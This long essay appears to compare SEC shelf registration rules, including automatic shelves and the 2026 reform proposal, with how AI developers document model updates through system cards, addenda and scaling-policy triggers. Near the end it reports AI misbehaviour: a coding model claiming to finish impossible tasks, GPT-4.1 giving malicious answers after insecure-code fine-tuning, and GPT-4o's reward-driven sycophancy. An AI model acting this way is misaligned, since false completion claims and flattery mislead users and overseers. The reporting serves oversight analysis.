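A WKSI files an automatic version of Form S-3, called Form S-3ASR. Under Rule 462(e), in eCFR's *Immediate effectiveness of certain registration statements and post-effective amendments*, the form and any later amendments take effect when filed, so the company can start selling the same morning. It can leave the terms of that first sale for the supplement even if it already knows them, according to another staff answer reproduced by PwC.

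The SEC can still object afterwards that the company was not entitled to use the form. The company must then fix the problem before starting another offering, but the objection does not make its earlier sales unlawful. This protects investors from learning later that their bonds were never properly registered.

The base prospectus can contain very little detail. Any company using a shelf can leave out what it does not yet know, such as the price. Rule 430B lets a WKSI also leave out the plan for distributing the securities, any description of them beyond their name or class, whether the company or existing holders will sell them, and the names of any such holders. A WKSI also does not have to state how much it will sell. The SEC reasoned that buyers would lose nothing, because the company has to supply the missing information for each sale.

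Unlike an automatic shelf, an ordinary shelf takes effect only when SEC staff declare it effective, and they may review it first. The company and its lead underwriters request a date, as eCFR's *Acceleration of effective date* sets out. Until September 2025, a single commissioner could suspend the staff's decision by voting to review it. The SEC then ended that automatic suspension for decisions on effectiveness, according to the Federal Register (2025).

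| | Ordinary shelf | Automatic shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Companies that qualify for Form S-3 | WKSIs |
| When it takes effect | When SEC staff declare it effective, after any review | On filing |
| Amount of securities | Stated in advance | Can be left open |
| Adding a new class of securities | New registration statement | Amendment that takes effect on filing |
| Registration fees | Paid in advance on the stated amount | Paid at each sale, or earlier if the company prefers |
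| Renewal after three years | Sales can continue for up to 180 days while the new filing is pending | New filing takes effect at once |

Some WKSIs may want to delay effectiveness, perhaps so that the staff can settle a question first. They cannot do this with an automatic shelf, but they can file an ordinary one instead.

The SEC argued that immediate effectiveness raised no significant concern for investors. Companies with ordinary shelves were already selling without any review of individual offerings, and most of the information about them was in their periodic reports. The argument is fair, since automatic effectiveness removes one possible review every three years, when a company renews its shelf, and the staff might not have carried out that review anyway. But waiting for approval also gave the staff some bargaining power, because they could refuse to declare a shelf effective until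 the company had dealt with their questions about its annual report.

Both kinds of shelf expire after three years under Rule 415(a)(5). By then a company may have filed dozens of reports and supplements that all count as parts of one registration statement. The average company in the SEC's data made about four debt offerings a year, and one made 209 in one year. The SEC worried that nobody could tell exactly what such a statement contained, so it requires a new one that brings the information together. Unsold securities and unused fees can carry over.

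### A bond sale from morning to afternoon

A hypothetical offering by the manufacturer from the earlier examples shows how quickly this works. The company files its annual report in February 2026 and an automatic shelf on Monday, March 2. It files quarterly reports in May and August, and a current report in June when it appoints a new chief financial officer. On Tuesday, September 15, interest rates dip and the company decides to borrow $500 million.

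- At 7:30 a.m. the banks and their lawyers question the new chief financial officer and the auditor by telephone about anything that has changed since the August report.
- At 8:30 a.m. the company announces the sale. The banks send investors the base prospectus and a one-page term sheet with a provisional interest rate.
- From 9 a.m. investors place orders, and the banks adjust the rate to match demand.
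- At 2:30 p.m. the company and the banks agree on a price and a rate of 5.1%. The banks send out a final term sheet.
- At 3 p.m. the banks accept the first orders, and those investors are committed.
- By the end of Thursday, September 17, the company files the prospectus supplement and pays the registration fee.

The Thursday deadline comes from Rule 424(b), in eCFR's *Filing of prospectuses, number of copies*. The company must file the supplement by the second business day after it sets the price or first uses the supplement, whichever comes first. The fee is due by the same deadline. If the company tried in good faith to pay on time, it has four more business days to correct a mistake.

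By Thursday, the information about the company and its bonds is spread across several documents.

| Document | Filed | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Base prospectus | March 2 | The classes of securities the company may sell ("debt securities", "common stock"), and the reports it incorporates |
| Annual report | February | Business, risk factors, managers and audited accounts |
| Quarterly reports | May and August | Unaudited results and any material change in the risks |
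| Current report | June | The new chief financial officer |
| Prospectus supplement | September 17 | Amount, price, interest rate, maturity, underwriters, plan of distribution and use of the money |

Investors commit to buy two days before the supplement is due, so they rely on the term sheet for the details of the bond. Before 2005 the banks could not easily have sent one, because the law restricted written offers to the formal prospectus. The SEC now allows other written offers, which it calls free writing prospectuses, under certain conditions. Under Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act, a buyer can sue the seller over a misleading prospectus or sales pitch. The SEC's position is that this liability depends only on what the buyer had been told by the time of the commitment, so a correct supplement filed later does not excuse a misleading term sheet.

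No SEC examiner reads any of Tuesday's documents before the investors commit. The staff may well not have read the base prospectus or the 2026 annual report either, since they need to review each company's reports only once every three years. That leaves the banks to check the documents, and they have one morning to do it. In its 2004 proposal, the SEC asked whether it should revise Rule 176, on underwriters' investigations, but in 2005 it left the rule unchanged. In 2026, Clifford Chance advised companies to choose the future underwriters' law firm in advance and hold due diligence calls with each annual and quarterly report. These practices are close to those the SEC had approved by 1983.

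### Keeping the base up to date

By September the base prospectus is six months old, but legally it contains everything the company has reported since March. Under Rule 412, a new statement replaces any older one it conflicts with, and the newer document does not have to point out the conflict. If the annual report put a lawsuit's likely cost at $20 million and the August report puts it at $90 million, only the second figure counts for later buyers, and a reader has to compare the two reports to notice the change. Replacing a statement is not an admission that it was wrong, and earlier buyers can still bring claims based on what they were told when they bought.

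The company also promises, in an "undertaking", to disclose facts or events that represent a "fundamental change" in the information in the registration statement. Selling half of its factories would presumably count. Before 2005 it could disclose such a change through an amendment or a periodic report. Now it can also use a current report or a prospectus supplement, which is quicker.

The undertaking covers changes that are fundamental "individually or in the aggregate". A company therefore cannot avoid it by arguing that each of ten changes was minor if together they have made it a different business. This is relevant to Mowshowitz's worry about AI risk arguments that developers update in small steps. But the company must still judge for itself when the changes add up to a fundamental one, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that they do not.

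Many changes are material but not fundamental. The undertaking does not require the company to report these at once, but the company must disclose them by the next sale, because each sale resets the date used to determine its liability.

### Whose liability restarts at each sale

Under Section 11, a court asks whether the registration statement was accurate when it became effective. This is simple for a single offering. But a company may sell bonds from a shelf long after the original effective date, and a court that looked only at that date would ignore everything the company had reported since.

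Before 2005 this put banks in a worse position than the companies they worked for. Under the statute, an underwriter's liability is assessed as of the date it became an underwriter, if that was after the effective date, while the company could argue for using the effective date. The SEC considered the difference unwarranted. Under Rule 430B, each sale now creates a new effective date for the company and for the underwriters of that sale. The new date is when someone first uses the supplement or when the first buyer commits, whichever is earlier. For the manufacturer, that is 3 p.m. on September 15. The rule also makes the supplement part of the registration statement, so buyers can sue under Section 11 over errors in it.

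Suppose the August report overstated the manufacturer's profits. Buyers can sue the company and the banks over it under Section 11, because the report was part of the registration statement on September 15. But the sale does not give the directors a new date, so theirs is still March 2, before the August report existed. Their date moves when the company makes its annual update or discloses a fundamental change. The auditor's date moves when the company adds newly audited accounts or other material that needs the auditor's consent.

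The SEC had originally proposed a new date without these exceptions. Some commenters worried that this would increase liability for outside directors and auditors, and some thought auditors would have to give fresh consent at every sale. That would have been hard to do in a morning, so I can see why the SEC added the exceptions. But they weakened a check at a bad time, because quarterly figures are unaudited and companies often sell bonds soon after publishing them. WorldCom's false figures were first-quarter results, added to the registration statement less than three weeks before the sale. Under the 2005 rules, its directors would probably have had a good argument that they were not liable for those figures under Section 11. They could still have faced fraud claims, which are generally harder to prove because the investor has to show intent or recklessness.

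### Review after the sale

Because the SEC does not review an automatic shelf registration before it takes effect, it relies on reviewing periodic reports afterwards. Staff comments can lead a company to correct a report or change its next one. By 2005 the staff had begun to review more reports, partly to meet the requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The SEC acknowledged that companies can more easily ignore a comment sent after the fact. A WKSI no longer risks a delay to its next registration statement while it argues with the staff. Companies with ordinary shelves also face less pressure, because they need a new one only every three years. To replace that pressure, the SEC requires WKSIs and other larger reporting companies to describe in their annual reports any written staff comment on their periodic reports that has remained unresolved for a set period, if they consider it material.

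Many commenters opposed this, saying that companies already had enough reason to answer the staff and that investors might learn little from the disclosure. Some suggested that a WKSI be allowed to keep the comment private if it stopped selling securities until it had resolved the matter. The SEC refused, because investors who trade existing shares and bonds also need to know about the comment.

The rule can delay disclosure by more than a year, though, because it covers only comments that the staff sent more than 180 days before the end of the company's financial year and that are still open when it files the annual report. Suppose the staff question the manufacturer's accounts on August 1, 2026, and its financial year ends on December 31. The comment is too recent for the annual report due in early 2027. If it is still open when the company files its next report in early 2028, investors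 first read about it there, about 18 months after the staff raised it. The company can keep selling bonds from the shelf in the meantime.

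## 2006 to 2026: the record of automatic shelves and the plan to drop the size test

Automatic shelves have been available since December 2005, which should be long enough to learn whether companies grew careless once they could sell securities without waiting for the SEC's staff. But researchers have mainly studied a different part of the 2005 reform, which let companies speak more freely before an offering. There is fair evidence that companies disclosed more afterwards, but very little on whether those disclosures were true.

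### More disclosure before share offerings

Until 2005, a company that planned to sell shares had to limit what it told the public beforehand. Robertson (2020) explains that the usual justification for these "gun-jumping" rules is that companies would otherwise talk up their share price before selling. The 2005 reform relaxed the rules and gave the most freedom to well-known seasoned issuers (WKSIs).

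Shroff, Sun and colleagues (2013) found that companies published more before share offerings after the reform allowed them to say more. The extra disclosure was associated with lower information asymmetry (the gap between what managers know and what investors know) and a lower cost of raising equity. This is probably because investors pay less for new shares when they suspect managers of selling on undisclosed bad news, and publishing forecasts beforehand reduces that suspicion.

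The cause is harder to establish. Companies did not choose the date of the reform, which helps, but each still chose whether to sell shares and how much to publish beforehand. A company with good prospects might sell more shares and publish more.

Clinton, White and Woidtke (2014) reached similar results. They found that companies disclosed more before share offerings, that the quality of disclosure rose, and that companies could raise capital more easily, according to Hemmings, Hodgkinson and Wang (2018) in *Heterogeneous effects of the SEC's Securities Offering Reform*. Hemmings and colleagues doubt that every company benefited equally. Volatile, speculative stocks attract individual investors who like to gamble, so a company with such a stock has more to gain from hype.

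None of these findings directly measures accuracy. The finding of higher-quality forecasts comes closest, but a forecast can be detailed and useful to analysts and still rest on false accounts. The $700 million size test would allow a better comparison, because companies just above it could skip the staff's review of a new shelf and companies just below it could not. If the companies above it later had to correct their accounts more often, that would be evidence that the review had been useful. The three studies did not make this comparison. They also looked at share offerings, whereas many of the heaviest users of shelves sell debt.

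### Small companies and the one-third cap

The SEC also opened ordinary shelves to smaller companies. Form S-3 originally required a company to have a public float of generally $150 million to sell new shares on it, and the SEC cut this to $75 million in 1992 (SEC, 2007). From 2008, an exchange-listed company below that level could also use the form, but could sell no more than a third of its float in any 12 months. Lawyers call this a "baby shelf". A company with a float of $60 million could sell up to $20 million of shares a year.

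The SEC chose the cap after its staff studied how much companies sold. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), a coalition that wants tighter financial regulation, recounts that 75% of the listed companies in the staff's sample had sold the equivalent of no more than a third of their float in a year. The SEC reasoned that a larger sale would probably transform a small company, so the staff should have a chance to review it and underwriters should have more time to investigate.

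Matthew Gustafson and Peter Iliev (2017) compared the small companies affected by this change with larger ones that already had full access. The small companies roughly doubled their reliance on public share offerings and moved away from private placements, in which a company sells shares directly to a few investors, often at a discount. This is the best evidence that easier registration changes where companies raise money. The study did not measure the reliability of what the companies told buyers.

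### Waivers for large banks

Large banks sell securities constantly and are often in legal trouble, so they depend more than most companies on the SEC's power to waive ineligibility. In 2014 the SEC let the Royal Bank of Scotland keep its WKSI status after a court convicted a Japanese subsidiary of fraud for manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Commissioner Kara Stein dissented, warning that some firms had become "too big to bar". She dissented again in 2015, when the SEC granted waivers to banks that had pleaded guilty to manipulating currency markets.

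Stein objected that a bank that kept breaking the law kept receiving favors meant for companies with good records, and that automatic disqualification would deter nobody if the SEC routinely lifted it. Another commissioner, Daniel Gallagher, replied that disqualification was never meant as an extra punishment. Courts and enforcement officials already impose penalties, and on this view the SEC should ask only whether investors can still trust the company's disclosures. The staff's published waiver policy similarly gave weight to whether the misconduct involved disclosure.

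Gallagher's question is the right one for a disclosure rule, but it doesn't fully answer Stein's complaint. Traders who rig an interest rate don't help write the bank's annual report. Still, repeated offenses in several divisions are some evidence of how well managers know what their staff are doing, and investors rely on that knowledge. The banks also had less at stake than the argument suggested, because a bank without a waiver could still use an ordinary shelf.

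A reform the SEC proposed in May 2026 would change that. A company that committed certain violations would lose Form S-3 altogether for three years and have to register each offering separately, unless it got a waiver. The SEC's reason is that the reform would open the form to many new companies, some of which may be more likely to break the rules.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), whose members come from finance, business, law and universities, supports the wider access but opposes this penalty. It points out that large banks use shelves to meet capital requirements and to issue structured notes, which are bonds with customized payoffs, and that a violation in one subsidiary could interrupt both. It would keep the current rule, under which a violator loses only automatic effectiveness, and notes that the SEC has offered no evidence that this milder approach failed.

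I find the Committee's argument more persuasive, partly for a reason that Stein might accept. If losing the form would stop a large bank from funding itself, the SEC will be under great pressure to grant the waiver. It could more credibly refuse to waive a penalty that only made the bank wait for review. The new rule, as the Committee describes it, narrows the dispute in one respect by tying disqualification to fraud in a company's own filings or offering documents. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Registered Offering Process* (2026) adds that certain crimes would also disqualify a company.

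### The proposal of May 19, 2026

The penalty is a small part of the proposal, which would mainly stop the SEC from using size to decide which US companies get the faster procedures. The SEC would drop both the $75 million float test for unlimited sales on Form S-3 and the requirement to have reported for a year before using the form. It would keep WKSI status only for foreign companies. In its place, the SEC would create "eligible listed issuers", which qualify for Form S-3 and have common stock on a national exchange, and "seasoned eligible listed issuers", which have also been reporting for at least 12 months. Only the seasoned group could file automatic shelves.

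| Procedure | Test for US companies now | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shelf for an unlimited amount of shares | 12 months of reporting and a $75 million float | No minimum period or float |
| Sparser base prospectus, fees paid at each sale, freer communication before filing | WKSI status | Exchange-listed common stock |
| Automatic shelf | WKSI status | Exchange-listed common stock and 12 months of reporting |

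Under all of the proposed tests, a company must have filed all its required reports on time for the past 12 months or for as long as it has been reporting. The SEC would relax this slightly by letting a company stay eligible if it filed one report up to seven days late in a 12-month period, according to *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* by Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues. Shell companies, blank check companies and penny stock issuers could not use Form S-3. However, a company that went public by merging with a SPAC (a listed shell formed for that purpose) could use the form once the merger had turned it into an operating business.

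Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Under the present rules, it cannot use Form S-3 until it has reported for 12 calendar months, so it must wait until December 2027, however large it is. If its float is then above $700 million, as seems certain, it can go straight to an automatic shelf. Under the proposal, it could file an ordinary shelf as soon as the new rule took effect. If that happened in April 2027, Anthropic could file about eight months earlier, but the SEC's staff could review the filing and would have to declare it effective. Anthropic would still have to wait until the end of 2027 for an automatic shelf.

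Under the plan, newly public companies of any size could use Form S-3 immediately after their initial offerings (Cleary, 2026). Juarez and colleagues see some value in the current waiting period, because new public companies are still learning to report every quarter and their internal processes tend to improve with practice.

### How many companies, and how much money

The SEC estimates that the plan would let 1,127 more companies use Form S-3 and let another 1,023 sell without the one-third cap. The agency puts the annual benefit at $388,106 per filing for a company that moves from the long form, S-1, to Form S-3. If each of the 1,127 companies made one such filing a year, together they would gain about $437 million. The benefit per filing matters most to small companies, because it is nearly 2% of a $20 million share offering but less than 0.1% of the manufacturer's $500 million bond.

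This figure includes both savings on lawyers and paperwork and an estimate of what a company gains by reaching the market faster. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund argues that including this estimate inflates the figure. The group also objects that the SEC did not estimate costs such as losses from fraud or from the dilution of existing shareholders. The SEC has whistleblower reports, referrals to its enforcement division and the results of its own staff reviews, but the group says the SEC used none of these to measure harm to investors.

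The group's argument that the cap rarely binds is weaker because it relies on the 2007 staff study, whose sample companies were larger and free to sell more. A company with a $30 million float and an expensive drug trial may well need more than $10 million in a year.

Automatic shelves would spread even further than ordinary ones. Ropes & Gray reports that about 74% of reporting companies would be seasoned eligible listed issuers, up from the 36% that were WKSIs in 2024. The SEC describes this as a possible increase of "over 200 percent", but going from 36% to 74% is an increase of about 106%. The SEC most likely meant that the new number would be 206% of the old one.

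The 12-month condition would exclude very few companies. Of the 4,203 that the SEC expects to be eligible listed issuers, 4,114 would also be seasoned, so 89 would have to wait. The number waiting is probably somewhat higher, because the SEC counted only companies that had filed an annual report and so missed some of the newest. Even so, almost any listed company that files on time and stays out of serious trouble could use the automatic shelf registration that the SEC reserved for the largest companies in 2005.

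### From a market following to a reporting record

In 1982 the SEC based Form S-3 on the efficient market theory and used size as evidence that enough people followed a company. The SEC now treats size and reporting history as stand-ins for whether investors can get the information. When it introduced the first short form in 1967, investors had to visit a public reference room or pay for copies to read a company's filings. Now every filing is online and free, and the SEC notes that 96% of American adults use the internet, up from 71% in 2007. It argues that if the reports are available to everyone, eligibility should depend on whether the company files them fully and on time.

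Critics reply that the SEC used to ask whether the market follows a company and now asks only whether the company's filings are easy to obtain. In 2007 the American Bar Association and others asked the SEC to drop the float test. It refused, although it accepted that the internet had made filings far easier to obtain, and wrote, "Technology can facilitate and enhance market following, but it does not ensure it." A small company's annual report may be easy to find online and still have almost no readers, in which case the 1982 argument for a short prospectus fails.

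Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial rules, bases much of its case on statements in the SEC's proposal. The SEC concedes that the newly eligible companies may have fewer analysts following them, less press coverage and a wider gap between what managers and investors know, and that fraud and manipulation "can occur more easily when there is less Commission staff review and underwriter diligence". The SEC answers that it has excluded the riskiest kinds of company, and that anti-fraud rules deal with manipulation more precisely than a size test does. Better Markets points out that anti-fraud rules mostly operate after investors have lost money.

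Some evidence suggests that small companies are less reliable. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund cites a 2007 letter in which the Council of Institutional Investors reported that most financial reporting fraud occurred at companies with well under $100 million in assets. But most public companies are small, so they could account for most of the fraud without having a higher rate of it. The Fund makes a stronger point about auditors. In 2007 the SEC expected that small companies would soon need an outside auditor's opinion on their internal controls, and said it might reconsider the limits on Form S-3 after that. In 2010 Congress instead exempted companies with a float below $75 million, and the SEC widened the exemption in 2020. Many of the companies that would gain access therefore have internal controls that no auditor has ever certified.

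Investors can tell from a year of on-time reports that the company has closed its books several times and met its deadlines. An auditor has usually examined one set of annual accounts by then. But on-time filing is only weak evidence that the reports are accurate. WorldCom was listed, had reported for years and filed on time, so it would have passed both the proposed test and the size test.

A reporting record is also the easier test to apply to AI. Anyone can check whether and when a developer published the system cards it promised, but no market price reflects how closely outsiders read them. As in securities law, though, a developer with inaccurate disclosures could still pass the test unless someone also checked whether its earlier cards were right.

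In the same month, the SEC also proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of every quarter, which makes its argument harder to defend. If the manufacturer chose to do so and sold bonds in July, its most recent full set of figures would be from February's annual report. It would still have to disclose material changes by the time of the sale, but it would not have the routine of preparing a quarterly report to help it notice them. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund objects that the SEC has not studied the two changes together. It also cites a report that the agency's workforce has shrunk by nearly a fifth, which is a concern because the system relies on staff reading periodic reports after the sale.

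Supporters include the Joint Trades Coalition (2026), which welcomed the proposal as an overdue modernization. Juarez and colleagues, who are lawyers at Mayer Brown, find the SEC's rationale persuasive but expect a dispute over whether access to information is all that matters. They put most weight on the requirement to report fully and on time, backed by liability, underwriters' investigations and staff review. Automatic shelves leave less room for investigation or review.

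### The October letter and the state of the rule

In an October 30, 2026 letter listed on the SEC's *Comments on Registered Offering Reform* page, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the SEC to withdraw this proposal and others that would reduce what public companies disclose. SEC Chair Paul Atkins wants to reverse the long fall in the number of listed companies. The senators argue that lighter disclosure will not achieve this, because companies stay private mainly to take advantage of loose rules on private fundraising. By their figures, companies using the most common exemptions from registration raised $588 billion in 2009 and nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025.

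This is a reasonable objection to the claim that easier shelves will persuade private companies to list. A saving of $388,106 per filing is small compared with the cost and liability of becoming a public company. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that listed companies will sell more of their shares publicly, since Gustafson and Iliev found that small companies did so after 2008. Investors may not gain from that shift, however. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund argues that private buyers question managers, inspect documents and negotiate warranties, and that other shareholders benefit from this scrutiny.

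As a fallback, the group asks for a trial in which the SEC would open the form only to exchange-listed companies for a limited period. The change would lapse unless the SEC renewed it. During the trial, the agency would track restatements, late filings, investor losses and actual savings. It would also collect the data on accuracy that the studies of the 2005 reform lack. Rule 415 also began on a temporary basis.

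The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late November 2026, four months after the comment period closed, so the 2005 size test still applied to automatic shelves. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), dated November 23, expects final rules from the wider program in early 2027, but warns that they may not outlast the current administration, which has two years left.

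## 2023 to 2025: how AI developers documented model updates before the law required it

The SEC took decades to work out how a company could sell securities under one base document with short supplements. AI developers developed a rough version of this within a year of Anthropic's first safety framework, without a legal requirement to do so. They also decided for themselves which releases needed a document, and in 2025 some important releases had none or got one late.

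### Addenda to system cards

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it supplemented its long Claude 3 model card with the eight-page *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* instead of writing a new card. It kept the addendum short because the model had evolved from the Claude 3 family. In October 2024 it added a second *Model Card Addendum* for Claude 3.5 Haiku and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept its old name. The *Claude 3 Model Card* opens with dated notices of both addenda, so a reader who starts there can find them. But no rule like the SEC's Rule 412 determines which statement counts if two of them conflict.

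OpenAI used addenda to document variants of existing models. *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) covers codex-1, a version of o3 trained further for software engineering. The seven-page *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) covers GPT-5-Codex, a similar variant of GPT-5. The table compares the GPT-5-Codex addendum with the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) |
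|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Scores of the Claude 3 models, for comparison | How OpenAI trained codex-1 to refuse malware requests, almost word for word from the May addendum |
| Tested anew | Reasoning, coding, vision and refusals; weapons knowledge, cyberattack skills and autonomy | Refusals in 11 categories, jailbreaks, malware requests, hidden malicious instructions and cyberattack skills |
| Taken from earlier work | The full risk evaluation, which Anthropic had run only on Claude 3 Opus | The "High" rating for biological and chemical risk, and the safeguards that go with it |

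Anthropic tested more than its own policy required, and the UK's AI Safety Institute examined a near-final version of the model. But Anthropic described the results of its catastrophic-risk tests in three sentences, without scores. It reported that the model had become more capable in the risky areas but had stayed below the company's thresholds. Anthropic disclosed that the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, but not how close it had come to a threshold for weapons.

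OpenAI gave more figures for GPT-5-Codex and wrote that the model did better than o3 on all the baseline safety tests. But in its table, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.945 on the test for sexual content involving minors, below o3's 0.957 (higher is safer). The gap is small and may well be noise, but an examiner would probably have noticed the error and sent a comment.

For codex-1, OpenAI relied on the o3 card's assessment of severe risks. It argued that the extra training had changed the model's coding style and safety but had little effect on its most dangerous capabilities, and cited similar scores on a coding benchmark as evidence. Those scores are weak evidence about biological risk, though practice at fixing software also seems unlikely to teach a model to make a pathogen.

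The new tests produced a finding more useful to customers, which was that the system often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. OpenAI trained the model against this, and the share of cases in which it correctly admitted failure rose from 15% to 85% on a set of artificial examples. Readers could not have learned about this problem from the o3 card's assessment of severe risks.

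OpenAI then went back and forth between the two formats. In November 2025, it published a separate card, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). A month later, the next coding model got only the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), although OpenAI described its cybersecurity capabilities as significantly stronger. The following coding model had a separate card again, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), and was the first that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI seems to have based the format on whether a model was a tuned version of one that already had a card, in which case it got an addendum. That is a sensible way to organize documents, but readers can learn little from the format about how much risk a release adds.

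Anthropic now writes full cards even for models that are not its most capable. It wrote one for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, while noting that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. An addendum relying on the cards of stronger models could easily have missed this increase.

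### Triggers for a new risk assessment

A short addendum depends on an earlier assessment, so a developer needs a rule for deciding when that assessment is out of date. Anthropic's first rule, from September 2023, is quoted in a comment on *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

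Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a developer trains a new model with twice the computing power of the old one and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold, and the new model should perform about as well as the old one would have with four times the computing power. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of a fourfold increase over Claude 3 Opus, so Anthropic did not have to repeat the full evaluation, even though the new model solved far more of the coding problems.

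Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the factor of four and doubled the interval. Anthropic would first make a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met that test in either of two ways:

- It performed better on automated tests in risky areas, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
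- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model had accumulated.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

The baseline was well chosen because a developer could not avoid a full assessment by moving in small steps. If Anthropic released two upgrades in a row, each with 2.5 times the effective compute of the model before, neither step would reach the fourfold threshold. Together they would come to 6.25 times, so the second upgrade would need a full assessment. Similarly, a company with a shelf registration must consider whether its changes are fundamental "in the aggregate".

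The six-month condition was cruder because it counted only calendar time, whether the changes in that period were minor adjustments or breakthroughs. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure how much fine-tuning had improved a model.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations after finding the shorter one hard to keep, because it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Its policy page disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A commenter on *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* considered the new rule weaker and objected that Anthropic promised only to test "routinely" when it could have promised a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee, replying to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, acknowledged significant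 shortcomings in drawing out the models' abilities but thought the models were so far below the thresholds that the risk of crossing one was low.

Anthropic's reason is believable, since a rushed test that underestimates a model can do more harm than a thorough test a few months later. But a six-month interval suits an industry that releases models less often than today's. At the ten-week pace of its latest upgrade, Anthropic could make two releases before the six-month limit required a new assessment, as long as effective compute rose less than fourfold.

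In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and dropped the numerical test. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models, whether or not it has just released one. Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. A similar rule, with a 30-day deadline, covers riskier models it uses only internally.

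This comes close to the system Milton Cohen wanted for securities, in which companies would disclose most information through regular reports. However, the reports still rely on past experience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, bases part of its case against severe hidden misalignment on the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The trigger for public releases also depends only on capability, so it would not apply to a model like Sonnet 5, which was no more capable than Anthropic's larger models but somewhat worse aligned than its predecessors.

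Other developers have moved away from numerical triggers for testing too. In December 2023 OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Google's 2025 revision called only for regular evaluations, with extra ones for exceptional jumps in capability. OpenAI's 2025 revision covers new frontier models, changes in deployment that make the earlier report inapplicable, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. The last category is slightly circular, because a developer has to test an update to learn how large the gains are.

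### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. It still improved considerably on GPT-4o, the model it was meant to replace for many uses. GPT-4.1 scored about 55% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

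Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, replied that system cards are the industry's main way to tell the public what safety tests a company has run. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that better performance made a card more important, since more capable models can pose more risk.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page with safety scores for its models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that GPT-4.1 brought no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3. This is a fair argument about weapons and cyberattacks, because if o3 cannot give a novice much help with a biological weapon, a weaker model probably can't either.

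But the argument does not extend to behavior, because a weaker model can be easier to manipulate or less honest. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers more often than GPT-4o after his group fine-tuned both on insecure code. A short addendum is meant to record this kind of difference between a model and the one it replaced, even if few customers would fine-tune on insecure code on purpose. OpenAI could have written one for GPT-4.1, as it did for codex-1 a month later.

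Google gave a different reason for delaying Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. It released the model without one on March 25, 2025, promoted it as its most intelligent, and within days offered it to free Gemini app users. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had tested the model for safety, and would publish a card when it made the model generally available.

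Google published a six-page card 22 days after the release, on April 16. The card did not mention Google's own safety framework, and Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said it contained too little to show whether Google was keeping its public commitments. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

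A limited trial helps a developer find problems, and a full report may have to wait for the results. But a release to anyone with a free account is hardly a limited trial, even if the developer calls it one. In securities law, the supplement is due by the second business day after pricing, regardless of how the company describes the bonds.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, when GPT-4o was almost a year old, OpenAI had already made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. The next update went wrong, and OpenAI explained what happened in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the source of most of the details below. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" but compared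 the second to a good engineering report on an outage.

To update a model like this, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people. It also believes that users' preference for agreeable answers probably made the problem worse.

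The update did well on most of the checks before launch:

- Automated tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who tried it by hand thought it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

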